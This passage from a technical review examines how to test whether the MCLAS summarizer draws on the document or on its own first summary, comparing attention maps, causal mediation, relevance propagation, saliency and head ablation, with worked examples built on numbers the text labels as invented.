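The cascade and joint hypotheses predict self-attention from each word to its counterpart in the first summary. This pattern is also compatible with the direct hypothesis if the heads retrieve document content from the states at those positions. Cross-attention to the same parts of the document during both summaries suggests the direct or joint hypothesis, but it can occur in a cascade if those heads contribute little. Heads that seem to stop attending to the document after the separator suggest a cascade, but the decoder may still use document content through other heads or the state path. So all three patterns that Bai and colleagues counted, in 23, 28 and 20 heads, can occur under any of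 the hypotheses.

Disabling heads can show that they affect the output but leave unclear where the useful information came from. If researchers disable the self-attention translation heads, the decoder loses both the first summary's words and any document content stored at their positions. A large drop in the second summary's quality would therefore show that this route matters without confirming the cascade hypothesis. Researchers would also have to supply the same first summary in every run and disable heads only after the separator. Otherwise, disabling them could damage the first summary and, through it, the second.

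The equations describe what happens when one source changes and the other stays the same, so editing the inputs tests them more directly. *Listening or Reading?* (Romero-Díaz, Gállego and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to a speech model that writes a transcript before its translation. Corrupting the transcript should harm the translation as much as it would in a cascade if the model relied only on the transcript, and less if it also used the audio. The standard model behaved much like a cascade.

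Comparing unedited outputs is much less informative. Sperber and colleagues (2020) measured whether errors in the transcript and the translation tended to occur on the same recordings. For English to German, the correlation was 0.396 in the pipeline, where transcript errors can pass into the translation. It was almost as high, 0.346, for two separately trained models with no connection between them, presumably because difficult recordings cause trouble for both. Likewise, two summaries of a difficult news story could both be flawed without either causing the other's mistakes.

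### A worked example with two death tolls

The numbers in this example are invented. A Chinese news story reports a crash, and the decoder has written a Chinese summary and the English words "The crash killed". We prepare two versions of the story that differ only in the death toll, 7 or 9, and two versions of the summary that differ in the same way. For each of the four combinations, we record the probability that the next English word is "nine".

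| | First summary: 7 | First summary: 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Document: 7 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Document: 9 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The two rows would be identical under the cascade hypothesis, and the two columns would be identical under the direct hypothesis. Here both sources matter for the same token, so the joint hypothesis is correct for this word.

Changing the document from 7 to 9 raises the probability by 0.16 if the first summary gives 7, and by 0.30 if it gives 9. Changing the first summary raises it by 0.56 if the document gives 7, and by 0.70 if it gives 9. The first summary clearly has more influence. The effect of each source also depends on the other, and the size of this interaction is

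$$0.90 - 0.20 - 0.60 + 0.04 = 0.14$$

The interaction depends on the scale, so it does not by itself show that the decoder compares its two sources. The odds of "nine", meaning $p/(1-p)$, are 1/24 and 3/2 in the top row and 1/4 and 9 in the bottom row. Changing the document multiplies the odds by 6 in either column, and changing the first summary multiplies them by 36 in either row, so there is no interaction in log odds. This pattern would arise if each source added a fixed amount to the score for "nine" before the final softmax. The joint hypothesis requires both sources to have an effect, but not to interact.

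A different decoder might be likely to write "nine" only when both sources give 9. Suppose the probability is 0.90 in that case and 0.04 for the other three combinations of 7 and 9. If we start with both sources at 7 and change either one, the probability stays at 0.04, and we might conclude that neither source matters. If we start with both at 9, changing either one lowers the probability by 0.86. A good experiment therefore needs to test all four combinations.

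### Direct and mediated effects

In the four-way test, we choose the first summary ourselves. Normally the decoder writes it, so a change in the document can have an effect both directly and through the first summary. Causal mediation analysis, a statistical method, separates these two effects. Here the first summary is the mediator, the variable in the middle.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may also affect the disease. The drug's natural direct effect is the change it would cause if each patient took as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. The natural indirect effect, or mediated effect, is the change if patients didn't get the drug but took as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

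Using the probabilities in the first table, suppose the decoder copies the death toll correctly into its first summary. Changing the toll in the document from 7 to 9 then changes it in the first summary too, and the probability of "nine" rises from 0.04 to 0.90, a total effect of 0.86. The natural direct effect, from changing the document but keeping 7 in the first summary, is 0.16. The natural indirect effect, from keeping 7 in the document but inserting the first summary that the document with 9 would have produced, is 0.56.

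These two add up to only 0.72. The missing 0.14 is the interaction. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, divide a total effect into four parts that account for it:

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect: the document changes, the first summary stays at 7 | 0.16 |
| Reference interaction: interaction with a 9 already in the first summary before the document changes | 0 |
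| Mediated interaction: interaction that arises because the document changes the first summary | 0.14 |
| Pure indirect effect: the first summary changes, the document stays at 7 | 0.56 |
| Total effect | 0.86 |

Another option is to measure the indirect effect with the document already changed, as in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022). The indirect effect in the example is then 0.70, and adding the direct effect of 0.16 gives the total effect of 0.86. But this assigns the whole interaction to the first summary. A claim such as "most of the effect goes through the first summary" should therefore state which definition of the indirect effect it uses.

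Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied the method to language models, using individual neurons and attention heads as mediators. In one example, replacing "nurse" with "man" in "The nurse said that" raised the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" as the next word from 0.14 to 13.1. To measure the direct effect, they changed the word but held the chosen component at its original value. To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" and gave the component the value it takes with "man". Researchers can run a model repeatedly on the same sentence, whereas in a drug trial they can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug. They found that the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total, which surprised them because the model is nonlinear.

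A direct effect is defined relative to a mediator. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) uses the term for a component's influence on the output that doesn't pass through any later component. When the mediator is the wording of the first summary, the document's direct effect includes everything that bypasses those words. The direct effect of 0.16 therefore combines the effects of the state path and the late path, so finding it would not show that the decoder takes information from the document again while writing in English.

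One way to separate the two is to use Pearl's path-specific effects, where a change travels along selected paths while every other path keeps its original input. An experimenter could do this in MCLAS by switching documents at the separator. The decoder's mask lets the states for the first summary stay fixed while the decoder writes the second.

Suppose the Chinese summary gives 7 throughout. To measure the state path, the experimenter computes the states of the first summary with the document that gives 9, then switches to the one that gives 7. To measure the late path, the experimenter reverses the order. If the probability of "nine" rises from 0.04 to 0.11 in the first test and to 0.08 in the second, the odds have tripled through the state path and doubled through the late path. Multiplied together, these account for the sixfold increase from changing the document. In this invented case,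 more of the document's direct effect would come from information stored in the decoder's states during the Chinese summary than from cross-attention during the English one.

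## How far attention weights measure influence

Bai and colleagues inferred what each head does from where its attention weights fall. How well this works depends on how closely the weights track influence. Researchers have tested this mostly in translation models and more recently in speech models.

### Weight times vector

An attention map leaves out the value vectors and the output block. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, combine these two into a transformed vector, $f(u_i)$, for source token $i$. The head then adds

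$$\sum_i \alpha_i f(u_i)$$

to the residual stream. They measure each token's contribution by the length of its term, $\lVert \alpha_i f(u_i) \rVert$, so a large weight on a short vector counts for little.

Suppose a head reads two French words and the marker that ends the source sentence.

| Source token | Weight | Transformed vector | Weight times vector | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *chat* | 0.15 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.60) | 0.60 |
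| *dort* | 0.05 | (3, 0) | (0.15, 0) | 0.15 |
| End marker | 0.80 | (0.1, 0) | (0.08, 0) | 0.08 |

The three lengths add up to 0.83, and *chat* supplies 0.60 of that, or 72%, with only 15% of the weight. The end marker supplies about 10%, though an attention map would show a dark cell for it and little else.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured how often this happens by running 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT, the English relative of the model used to initialize MCLAS's encoder. The length of the transformed vectors typically varied by about 22% around each head's average. In the most variable head, it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The separator token that BERT inserts between passages often had a large weight and a short vector, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and length. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was only −0.06. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones,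 although their weights were no smaller on average. Attention maps can therefore be most misleading for special tokens and punctuation, and they also don't show that common words contribute less in BERT.

The length of a contribution is also an imperfect measure of influence. Two long contributions that point in opposite directions can cancel out, and later layers may not use what a head adds. Length measures what goes into the residual stream, which is closer to influence than the attention weight is, but it doesn't directly measure the effect on the next word.

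### Attention sinks and the 20 empty heads

The weights must sum to 1 even when nothing in the source is useful for the next word. In that case, a trained head can give most of its weight to a token whose vector is close to zero. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, found sinks in the cross-attention of a German-to-English translator with six layers of four heads. The end-of-sentence marker received large weights, but its value vectors had almost zero length. In one of five training runs from different random starting points, the sink was the final punctuation mark instead, so the type of token alone isn't enough to identify the sink.

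The sink received more than half the attention for 49.1% of prepositions and similar words, but only 6.8% of numbers. This makes sense because a decoder can often predict a preposition from the text it has already written, but has to get a number from the source.

In the example above, suppose the weight on the end marker, which acts as the sink, falls from 0.80 to 0.20, and the weights on *chat* and *dort* rise proportionally, to 0.60 and 0.20. The length of the head's total output then grows from 0.64 to 2.48. The weight on the end marker therefore controls how strongly the source words affect the output, even though the marker itself adds almost nothing.

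This may explain the 20 cross-attention heads in MCLAS that "focus on nothing" while the decoder writes the second summary. They could be putting their weight on a sink in the part of the document that the cropped maps leave out. If so, they add very little at that stage, and Bai and colleagues are right that they weaken the link to the document.

The weight could also be spread thinly. In a document of 500 tokens, equal weights would be 0.002 each, too faint to see on a plot. The head would then add the average of 500 vectors. If each had a length of 4 and they pointed in unrelated directions, the average would have a length of only about 0.18. But anything the vectors have in common, such as the topic of the story, would survive the averaging in full. A head whose map looks blank could therefore supply, at every word of the second summary, the information that the story is about a road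 accident.

Comparing the length of each head's output vector before and after the separator would help distinguish an attention sink from a shared topic vector. A sink should make the length drop sharply, while a shared topic vector could keep it large.

Some models don't need a sink. Gu, Sie and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, train with a softmax that has an extra 1 in the denominator:

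$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If a head reads three tokens and all their scores are −3, the ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.33. This version gives each 0.04, for a total of 0.13. In a model that uses this version, a blank row on an attention map would mean that the head takes in very little.

### What the rows and columns stand for

The encoder blends information from other words into each vector, which researchers call context mixing. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, estimated how much of each final encoder vector comes from the token at the same position. It was 41% in a German-to-English model and just over 47% in a multilingual one. (Value Zeroing, a method that blanks one token's value vector at a time, gives another estimate of such mixing.)

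A vector can still be recognizable as a particular word when most of its content comes from other words. Ferrando and colleagues cite an earlier study of an encoder-only model in which a token contributed only about 10% to its own final vector, yet a classifier or nearest-neighbour search could identify the token from that vector 93% of the time. In MCLAS, a head that attends to "police" may therefore be passing on information about the number of officers or what they did.

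The rows are ambiguous too, because a decoder step reads the last word written and predicts the next one, so each row of attention weights could be labeled with either word. Kobayashi and colleagues give the example of a translation model that has just read "a" and is about to write "student". Heads in the lower layers attend to the German word for "a", and heads in the upper layers attend to the German word for "student".

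They compared both readings with human-annotated word pairs, using the alignment error rate (lower is better). The table gives the result for the best layer.

| Which English word the row stands for | Attention weights | Contribution lengths |
|---|---|---|
| The word about to be written | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| The word just read | 29.8 | 25.0 |

GIZA++, a program built for word alignment, scored 21.0. Lengths did better than weights in both comparisons, but the choice of row label made a bigger difference.

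The 23 self-attention translation heads in MCLAS seem to connect the last word the decoder wrote with its counterpart in the first summary. Bai and colleagues also list 12 heads that attend to the current word itself, and a decoder can attend to a word only after writing it, so the "current word" is probably the last one written. To translate, however, the decoder needs the counterpart of the next word.

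Such a head could still help with translation. At each position in the first summary, the decoder predicted the next word, and its upper layers may hold that prediction. A head that attends to the position matching the last word written could retrieve the prediction of the word after it. This is only a possibility, and testing it would require examining what the heads transfer as well as where they attend.

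### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) examined whether attention weights explain the output of text classifiers. One test shuffled a model's attention weights to see whether its prediction changed. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, quotes Jain and Wallace's conclusion that attention weights "largely do not" provide meaningful explanations. It also quotes Serrano and Smith, who called the weights "only noisy predictors of even intermediate components' importance". According to Papi and colleagues, Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, proposed conditions under which attention can explain a model's behaviour.

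Part of the disagreement is about what it shows when different attention weights lead to the same prediction. The original weights weren't necessary for that prediction, but they may still have produced it. Even so, an attention map alone doesn't show whether the most heavily weighted word affected the prediction.

Results from classifiers also don't necessarily apply to translation. A classifier may choose between only two labels, so its prediction can easily stay the same when the attention weights change. A translation model chooses from tens of thousands of words, but it can also use the text it has already generated.

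In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) ran the test on a German-to-English translator, a recurrent network with a single attention mechanism. They changed the weights for one output word at a time and left the rest of the translation alone. The table shows how often the model still produced the same word. Function words include "the" and "of", while content words have more meaning of their own.

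| Change to the weights | Function words kept | Content words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle them | 33% | 6% |
| Make them all equal | 53% | 11% |
| Remove the largest | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of the above | 68% | 21% |
| Keep only the largest | 71% | 83% |
| Set them all to zero | 9% | 0% |

Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention alone can't reliably explain the model's decisions. That conclusion is fair for function words and for the end-of-sentence marker, which survived at least one of the three alterations to the weights 94% of the time. The evidence for attention is much stronger for content words. Four in five of them changed under all three alterations, and keeping only the largest weight was usually enough to preserve them. However, the 21% of content words that survived at least one alteration is a minimum, because other alterations might have preserved more.

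Context mixing may also partly explain their main example. The model translated *verfügbar* as "accessible" even after they moved the attention from that word to *alle*. Because *alle* comes immediately before *verfügbar* and the encoder is bidirectional, the vector for *alle* probably contained information about *verfügbar*. The example shows that the column label can be wrong about where the information came from, but not that the model could do without the information.

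Two years later, the same researchers objected to treating this as a yes-or-no question. In *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021) defined the faithfulness of a model's attention as the share of output words that change under all three alterations. For German to English, faithfulness was 76% for content words and 32% for function words. They then trained the model further, with an added objective that lowered the probability of its original word whenever they altered the weights. Faithfulness rose to 89% for content words and 86% for function words, with no loss of translation quality.

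Since training can change the score this much, researchers have to measure the reliability of attention maps for each model. These results come from recurrent networks with one attention mechanism. The researchers expected larger models to do worse, because a stronger decoder is better at guessing the next word on its own. Nobody has measured how faithful the cross-attention heads in MCLAS are.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà offer a qualified defence of attention. They added small amounts of random noise to either the source or the translation so far, and measured how much the probability of the next word varied. In their example, the word "gentlemen" in "ladies and gentlemen" depended heavily on the English text before it, and the cross-attention gave large weights to the sink. Those weights are wrong as an alignment, but they correctly indicate that the source had little influence. Readers can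 interpret them this way only if they know which token is the sink, and identifying it requires the vector lengths as well as the weights.

A practical comparison supports this. Gu and colleagues removed 80% of the image tokens from a version of T5Gemma 2 and tested it on questions about charts. Accuracy was 51.8 when they kept the tokens that had received the most attention, and 63.0 when a small trained component chose the tokens. The trained component had learned from the task, so the gap doesn't purely measure how misleading attention is. Still, the model needed many tokens that didn't rank highly by attention.

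### One softmax for both sources

For MCLAS, the more important comparison is between the document and the first summary, which separately normalized weights can't settle. T5Gemma 2, with its single softmax, comes closer. Its developers, Zhang and colleagues, stack the decoder's own states $X$ and the encoder's output $H$ into one list, $[X;H]$, and compute

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{(XW_Q)\,([X;H]W_K)^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)[X;H]W_V$$

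with a mask that hides later tokens. Gu and colleagues, who built on the model, also describe a single normalization.

Within one head, the attention weights on the source and the prefix (the text already written) are then directly comparable, and the head applies the same value and output matrices to source and prefix alike.

But a source with 75% of the weight isn't necessarily three times as influential as the prefix. Suppose the transformed vectors have a length of 0.5 for the source tokens and 3 for the prefix tokens, and the vectors within each group point the same way. The source then contributes 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 and the prefix 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, twice as much as the source. As with the state path in MCLAS, some of the prefix's apparent contribution came from the source.

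Vector lengths also allow a rough comparison in an ordinary decoder, because both attention steps add to the same residual stream. If self-attention adds a vector of length 2 and cross-attention adds one of length 0.5, self-attention contributes more at that layer, whatever the two attention maps look like. Accounting for the source information already in the decoder's states still requires tracing contributions back through all the layers.

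### Tracing a prediction back to its sources

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, use layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts from the score of the predicted word and works backwards. At each step it divides a unit's relevance among the unit's inputs. In the version they chose, only inputs that pushed the unit upwards get a share. If $z_{ij}^+$ is the positive part of what input $i$ adds to unit $j$, then, leaving out a constant term,

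$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+}$$

A unit with a relevance of 0.6 and inputs of 3, 1 and −2 would pass back 0.45, 0.15 and 0. The total stays the same from layer to layer. In the decoder, some of the relevance passes into the encoder at every cross-attention step, and the rest ends up on the words already written (the prefix). The shares of the source and the prefix therefore add up to 1 for each predicted word.

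They applied this to English-to-French translators. The source's share fell as the translation grew longer and dropped further for the end-of-sentence marker. Replacing the prefix with an unrelated French sentence also lowered the source's share, even when the replacement was only one token long. Models trained on more data, up to 30 million sentence pairs, generally relied more on the source.

The falling share calls for caution in interpreting MCLAS, because its prefix already contains a whole summary when it starts the second one. The document's share could be lower than at the start of the first summary simply because there is more text to draw on, so a lower share would not by itself be a sign of translation. NCLS, which writes only the second summary, would provide a baseline for the effect of a growing prefix.

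Voita and colleagues also found that the source's end-of-sentence marker contributed more than any other source token, which seems to contradict its role as a sink. They suggest that the decoder may use the marker to track its distance from the end. Another possible explanation is that their method passes relevance through the softmax as well as the values. A sink affects the output by drawing weight away from other tokens, and a method that includes the softmax can count this effect toward the sink's relevance. The length of the sink's contribution does not include this effect.

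Applying the method to MCLAS would be far more informative than counting heads. Each word of the second summary would get three shares of relevance, for the document, the first summary and the second summary so far. The method could also separate two of the paths from the previous section. Relevance entering the encoder from positions in the first summary would belong to the state path, and relevance entering from positions in the second summary would belong to the late path.

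The shares depend on the rule for dividing relevance, though, and another rule could give the document a different share. Voita and colleagues made the practical choice to leave out negative contributions because including them didn't produce reasonable-looking patterns.

Ferrando and colleagues take another approach in a method called ALTI+. They write the output of each attention step as a sum of vectors, one from each input, and give more credit to vectors that lie closer to the total. For an output $y$ and an input's vector $T_i$, the distance $d_i$ is the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates. The contribution is

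$$c_i = \frac{\max(0,\; \lVert y \rVert_1 - d_i)}{\sum_k \max(0,\; \lVert y \rVert_1 - d_k)}$$

where $\lVert y \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $y$.

Suppose a cross-attention step adds the vectors of two source tokens, (2, 0) and (−1, 0), to the decoder's existing vector, (2, 1). The result $y$ is (3, 1), so $\lVert y \rVert_1$ is 4. The L1 distances from $y$ to the three vectors are 2, 5 and 1. Subtracting each distance from 4 and counting negative values as 0 gives scores of 2 for the first token, 0 for the second and 3 for the existing vector, or 40%, 0% and 60% of the total. A measure based only on vector length would have credited the second token too, although adding it made the result smaller.

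The method then follows these contributions through the layers. Suppose, for simplicity, that a decoder has one position and two layers, and that the source directly supplies 40% of the first layer's output and 30% of the second's. The other 70% of the second layer's output comes from the first layer's output, which is 40% source, so the source's total share is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.58. An attention map can't show that the source accounts for most of the final vector despite supplying less than half at each layer.

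In the German-to-English model, the contributions from one layer's cross-attention had an alignment error rate of 38.8, compared with 41.4 for lengths and 47.7 for attention weights. This supports the method only indirectly, because a faithful explanation need not look like a human alignment, as Ferrando and colleagues note. The method also leaves out the decoder's feed-forward networks, which transform the output of the attention steps.

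Both methods divide credit into shares that sum to 1, so they cannot show that a decoder needed two sources together. In the earlier example, the decoder was likely to write "nine" only when the document and the first summary both gave 9. A 50–50 split between them would look the same as two independent contributions of equal size.

### Attention compared with saliency in speech models

Papi and colleagues made the most detailed recent comparison of cross-attention with another measure of influence, using three encoder-decoder speech models. One, with 125 million parameters, only transcribes English. The other two, with 474 million and 878 million, transcribe English and Italian and translate between the two. All the test recordings came from the European Parliament.

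They measured influence by perturbation saliency. They divided a recording's spectrogram, a picture of its sound energy by time and frequency, into small regions. They then silenced a random selection of regions, half of them on average, and measured how much the probabilities for each output token changed with the preceding text held fixed. After 20,000 repetitions, the regions whose removal changed the probabilities most had the highest saliency. Because attention has no frequency axis, they reduced each saliency map to one value per time step by taking the maximum across frequencies.

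For the smallest model, this procedure took about 27 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 2.5 minutes to produce the transcripts and attention weights. A close match between its results and the attention weights would therefore have been very useful.

In the English-only model, the correlation between a single head's weights and the saliency map ranged from −0.021 to 0.521. Averaging the eight heads in the last layer raised the correlation to 0.588, and averaging all 48 heads gave 0.577. Heads in the first two layers correlated only weakly with saliency, with layer averages of 0.111 and 0.178.

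For the two larger models, the table gives correlations for attention averaged over all heads and layers. The second pair of columns uses saliency for the encoder's output vectors rather than for the sound itself.

| Task | Sound, smaller model | Sound, larger model | Encoder output, smaller | Encoder output, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English transcription | 0.633 | 0.621 | 0.706 | 0.718 |
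| Italian transcription | 0.539 | 0.544 | 0.594 | 0.573 |
| English to Italian | 0.549 | 0.551 | 0.659 | 0.683 |
| Italian to English | 0.485 | 0.492 | 0.519 | 0.633 |

The English-only model reached 0.752 for the encoder's output. Context mixing predicts the higher values there, since cross-attention reads the encoder's vectors and not the sound. But even without the effect of mixing, attention and saliency differed considerably.

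The correlation also depended on the task. It was 0.633 when the smaller model transcribed English and 0.549 when it translated the same recordings. Attention weights can thus be a better guide to influence in one task than in another, even within the same decoder. This matters for MCLAS because Bai and colleagues compared a head's weights during the first summary with its weights during the second and assumed that they meant the same thing in both.

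Papi and colleagues say the correlations with the sound account for "49-63%" of the input's relevance, and those with the encoder's output for 52–75%. This misreads the statistic. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variance in saliency that a straight-line fit based on the weights would account for. Correlations of 0.49 to 0.63 therefore correspond to about 24% to 40% of the variance, and 0.52 to 0.75 to about 27% to 57%.

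Even the squared correlation is not a share of relevance. Suppose three time steps have saliencies of 1, 2 and 9, and attention weights of 0.318, 0.323 and 0.358. The correlation is perfect, because the weights lie on a straight line when plotted against the saliencies. But the third step has 75% of the saliency and only 36% of the attention. The paper's title, "Cross-attention is half explanation", refers to a moderate correlation, and the study does not measure what fraction of an explanation attention provides.

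Part of the correlation may also arise because speech and its transcript run in the same order, so both maps tend to follow a diagonal. A map based only on when each word should occur would probably correlate with saliency too, and would be a useful baseline, like the position rule for judging attention heads.

Another, more direct test removes the time steps or regions that a map ranks highest, 5% at a time, and tracks how quickly the transcript deteriorates. A higher score means that the transcript depended more on the parts the map ranked highest. For the English-only model, the full saliency map scored 91.3, the version reduced to time steps 52.9, and cross-attention 41.2. Most of the gap between the full saliency map and cross-attention therefore comes from the frequency axis, which attention lacks. When both covered only time steps, saliency scored 11.7 points higher.

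So averaged cross-attention contains information about which parts of the input matter, and it takes little computation to obtain. But for the 2021 head counts, Bai and colleagues labelled heads one at a time, and Papi and colleagues found the weakest and most erratic correlations for single heads. The speech study also held the preceding text fixed and compared parts of the recording only with one another, so even a perfect correlation in such a test would not show whether MCLAS takes a given word from the document or from its own first summary.

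## Removing attention heads to check their labels

Researchers can directly test what an attention head does by switching it off and measuring how the output changes, which is called ablation. If MCLAS's translation heads translate and its summarization heads summarize, removing one group should damage the second summary differently from removing the other, but Bai and colleagues didn't test this.

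### Masks, gradients and gates

The simplest method multiplies each head's contribution by a mask $\xi_h$ that is either 1 or 0. If head $h$ produces the vector $z^{(h)}$ and has the output block $W_O^{(h)}$, the attention step becomes

$$\text{output} = \sum_h \xi_h\, z^{(h)} W_O^{(h)}$$

Michel and colleagues set one mask at a time to 0 in a trained model, left everything else alone, and scored the output again. This takes a full run over the test set for every head, so they also used a cheaper estimate. If we let $\xi_h$ vary continuously, the slope of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ (the training error) at $\xi_h = 1$ suggests how much the loss would change if the mask moved to 0. The importance score is the average size of that slope over examples $x$:

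$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right|$$

One forward and one backward pass per example give the slopes for all heads at once. Without the absolute value, a head that lowers the loss by 0.4 on one example and raises it by 0.4 on another would score 0 instead of 0.4. However, taking the absolute value hides whether the head helps or hurts. The estimate also assumes that the loss changes linearly as a head is scaled from 1 to 0, so it can be wrong about the effect of removing the head completely.

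Voita and colleagues let training decide which heads to remove. They multiplied each head's output by a learned gate $g_i$ and wanted to penalize the number of gates that weren't zero, known as the $L_0$ norm. That number jumps from one integer to the next, so it has no useful gradient. They therefore made each gate random and penalized the expected number of open gates:

$$L_C = \sum_i \bigl(1 - P(g_i = 0)\bigr), \qquad L = L_{\text{xent}} + \lambda L_C$$

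Here $L_{\text{xent}}$ is the ordinary translation loss. With $\lambda = 0.01$, permanently closing a gate lowers the penalty by 0.01, so it reduces the total loss only if the translation loss rises by less than 0.01.

The gate values are sampled from the Hard Concrete distribution, which can produce exact zeros. Each sample starts as a number between 0 and 1, is stretched to a slightly wider range, such as −0.1 to 1.1, and is then set to 0 if it is below 0 or to 1 if it is above 1. For example, 0.05 becomes 0.05 × 1.2 − 0.1 = −0.04, which is set to 0. By the end of training, nearly every gate was either almost always open or almost always closed.

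Masks test the model as it is, whereas gates involve more training, during which the remaining heads can take on the functions of the closed ones. Voita and colleagues found that in heavily pruned encoders, heads that had attended to neighboring words began to track grammatical relations as well. Pruning with gates therefore shows how few heads a model can work with, but not necessarily what each head did before.

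### What to put in a removed head's place

Setting a head's output to zero can reduce performance for reasons unrelated to the head's labeled role. The later layers were trained with the head's usual output present, so removing it entirely may give them inputs unlike any they received in training. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with the head's average over many inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another input, chosen at random.

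Suppose a head adds 1.5 to the score for the word "nine" when the decoder summarizes one document, 0.9 when it summarizes another, and 1.2 on average over all documents.

| Replacement | Contribution to "nine" | Score lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | – |
| Zero | 0 | 1.5 |
| Mean over documents | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Output on the other document | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Most of this head's contribution does not depend on the input document, but zero ablation removes that part too, which makes the head look important. The other two methods remove only the part that varies with the input, which is usually what a label such as "summarization head" refers to.

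*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compared zero and mean ablation while cutting models down to the parts needed for one task. The reduced model needed more components to perform well with zero ablation than with mean ablation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds another option, which replaces a component's output with a constant optimized to do the least damage.

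For mean ablation, that paper calculates a separate average for each token position. This wouldn't suit MCLAS, because the separator's position varies between outputs. The average for position 60, for example, would mix tokens from first summaries with tokens from second summaries, which are in a different language. A better average would use only positions after the separator.

### Single heads and whole layers in translation

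Michel and colleagues tested a large English-to-French Transformer with six layers of 16 heads for each kind of attention and a BLEU score of 36.05. They removed the 96 encoder heads one at a time. Only eight removals changed BLEU significantly, and four of those raised it. With 96 tests at a 1% threshold, about one would be significant by chance.

Removing many heads at once gave a different result. The table shows how BLEU changed when one layer kept only its best head.

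| Kind of attention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | +0.24 | +0.06 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −1.55 | −13.56 |
| Encoder self-attention | −1.31 | −0.16 | +0.12 | −0.15 | +0.02 | −0.36 |
| Decoder self-attention | −0.03 | +0.12 | +0.18 | +0.17 | −0.04 | +0.24 |

Most layers still worked with only one head, but the last cross-attention layer clearly did not. Pruning each kind of attention across all layers showed the same pattern. Removing more than 60% of the cross-attention heads ruined the translations, while removing 80% of the heads from either encoder or decoder self-attention still left a BLEU score of about 30.

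Self-attention heads may still be needed in MCLAS, where decoder self-attention is the only direct route from the first summary to the second.

Voita and colleagues are best known for pruning 38 of 48 encoder heads in an English-to-Russian model and losing only 0.15 BLEU. They froze the decoder so that it couldn't take over the functions of the pruned heads. On film subtitles, which are shorter and simpler, they pruned 44 of the 48 and lost 0.25 BLEU. A later experiment in the paper is more relevant to the labels of decoder heads, because it used gates on all three kinds of attention. Each column of the table is one version of the model, and the last row is for models trained from scratch with the same heads.

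| Cross-attention heads left | 48 | 30 | 25 | 15 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder self-attention heads left | 48 | 31 | 21 | 13 | 9 |
| Encoder heads left | 48 | 14 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| BLEU, pruned | 29.6 | 29.62 | 29.36 | 29.06 | 28.90 |
| BLEU, trained from scratch | – | 29.47 | 28.95 | 28.56 | 28.41 |

Under heavy pruning, more cross-attention heads survived than encoder or decoder self-attention heads. The surviving cross-attention heads were mostly in the decoder's upper layers, while its surviving self-attention heads were mostly in the lower layers. Voita and colleagues suggest that the lower layers mainly model the target language and the upper layers bring in information from the source sentence. A count such as "28 of 48" doesn't reflect this difference because it treats heads in every layer the same.

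This model lost only 0.7 BLEU with a quarter of its cross-attention heads left. Michel and colleagues' model, which they didn't retrain, failed after losing somewhat fewer heads. The languages and model sizes also differed, but retraining probably explains much of the gap.

### A location head that summarization could do without

Cross-attention is easier to interpret in translation, where most output words have a counterpart in the source, than in summarization. Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, studied an English news summarizer with four layers of eight heads in both the encoder and the decoder. They measured how the heads specialized across 1,000 articles. Some cross-attention heads gave about 30% of their attention to names, which made up only 10% of the text. The head with the highest share had already stood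 out in their plots for highlighting places.

They then removed heads one at a time. Only removing the copy head, which the model had been trained to use for copying words from the article, changed ROUGE-1 significantly. Next, they pruned the model with Voita and colleagues' gates, without pruning decoder self-attention. They could remove 34 of 64 heads, 20 in the encoder and 14 in cross-attention, and ROUGE-1 fell only from 38.76 to 38.67. The location head was among those removed. All the heads that attended to neighboring positions remained, though attending to a neighbor has no obvious connection with summarizing.

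Baan and colleagues conclude that even heads with an interpretable role "do not affect model performance". This conclusion is too strong, because ROUGE-1 is a crude measure of what a location head might do. The reference summaries average 56 tokens, so one wrong place name lowers a summary's score by about 1/56, or 1.8 points. If removing the head caused such an error in one summary out of ten, the average would drop by only 0.18 points. Checking the place names directly would have been a fairer test.

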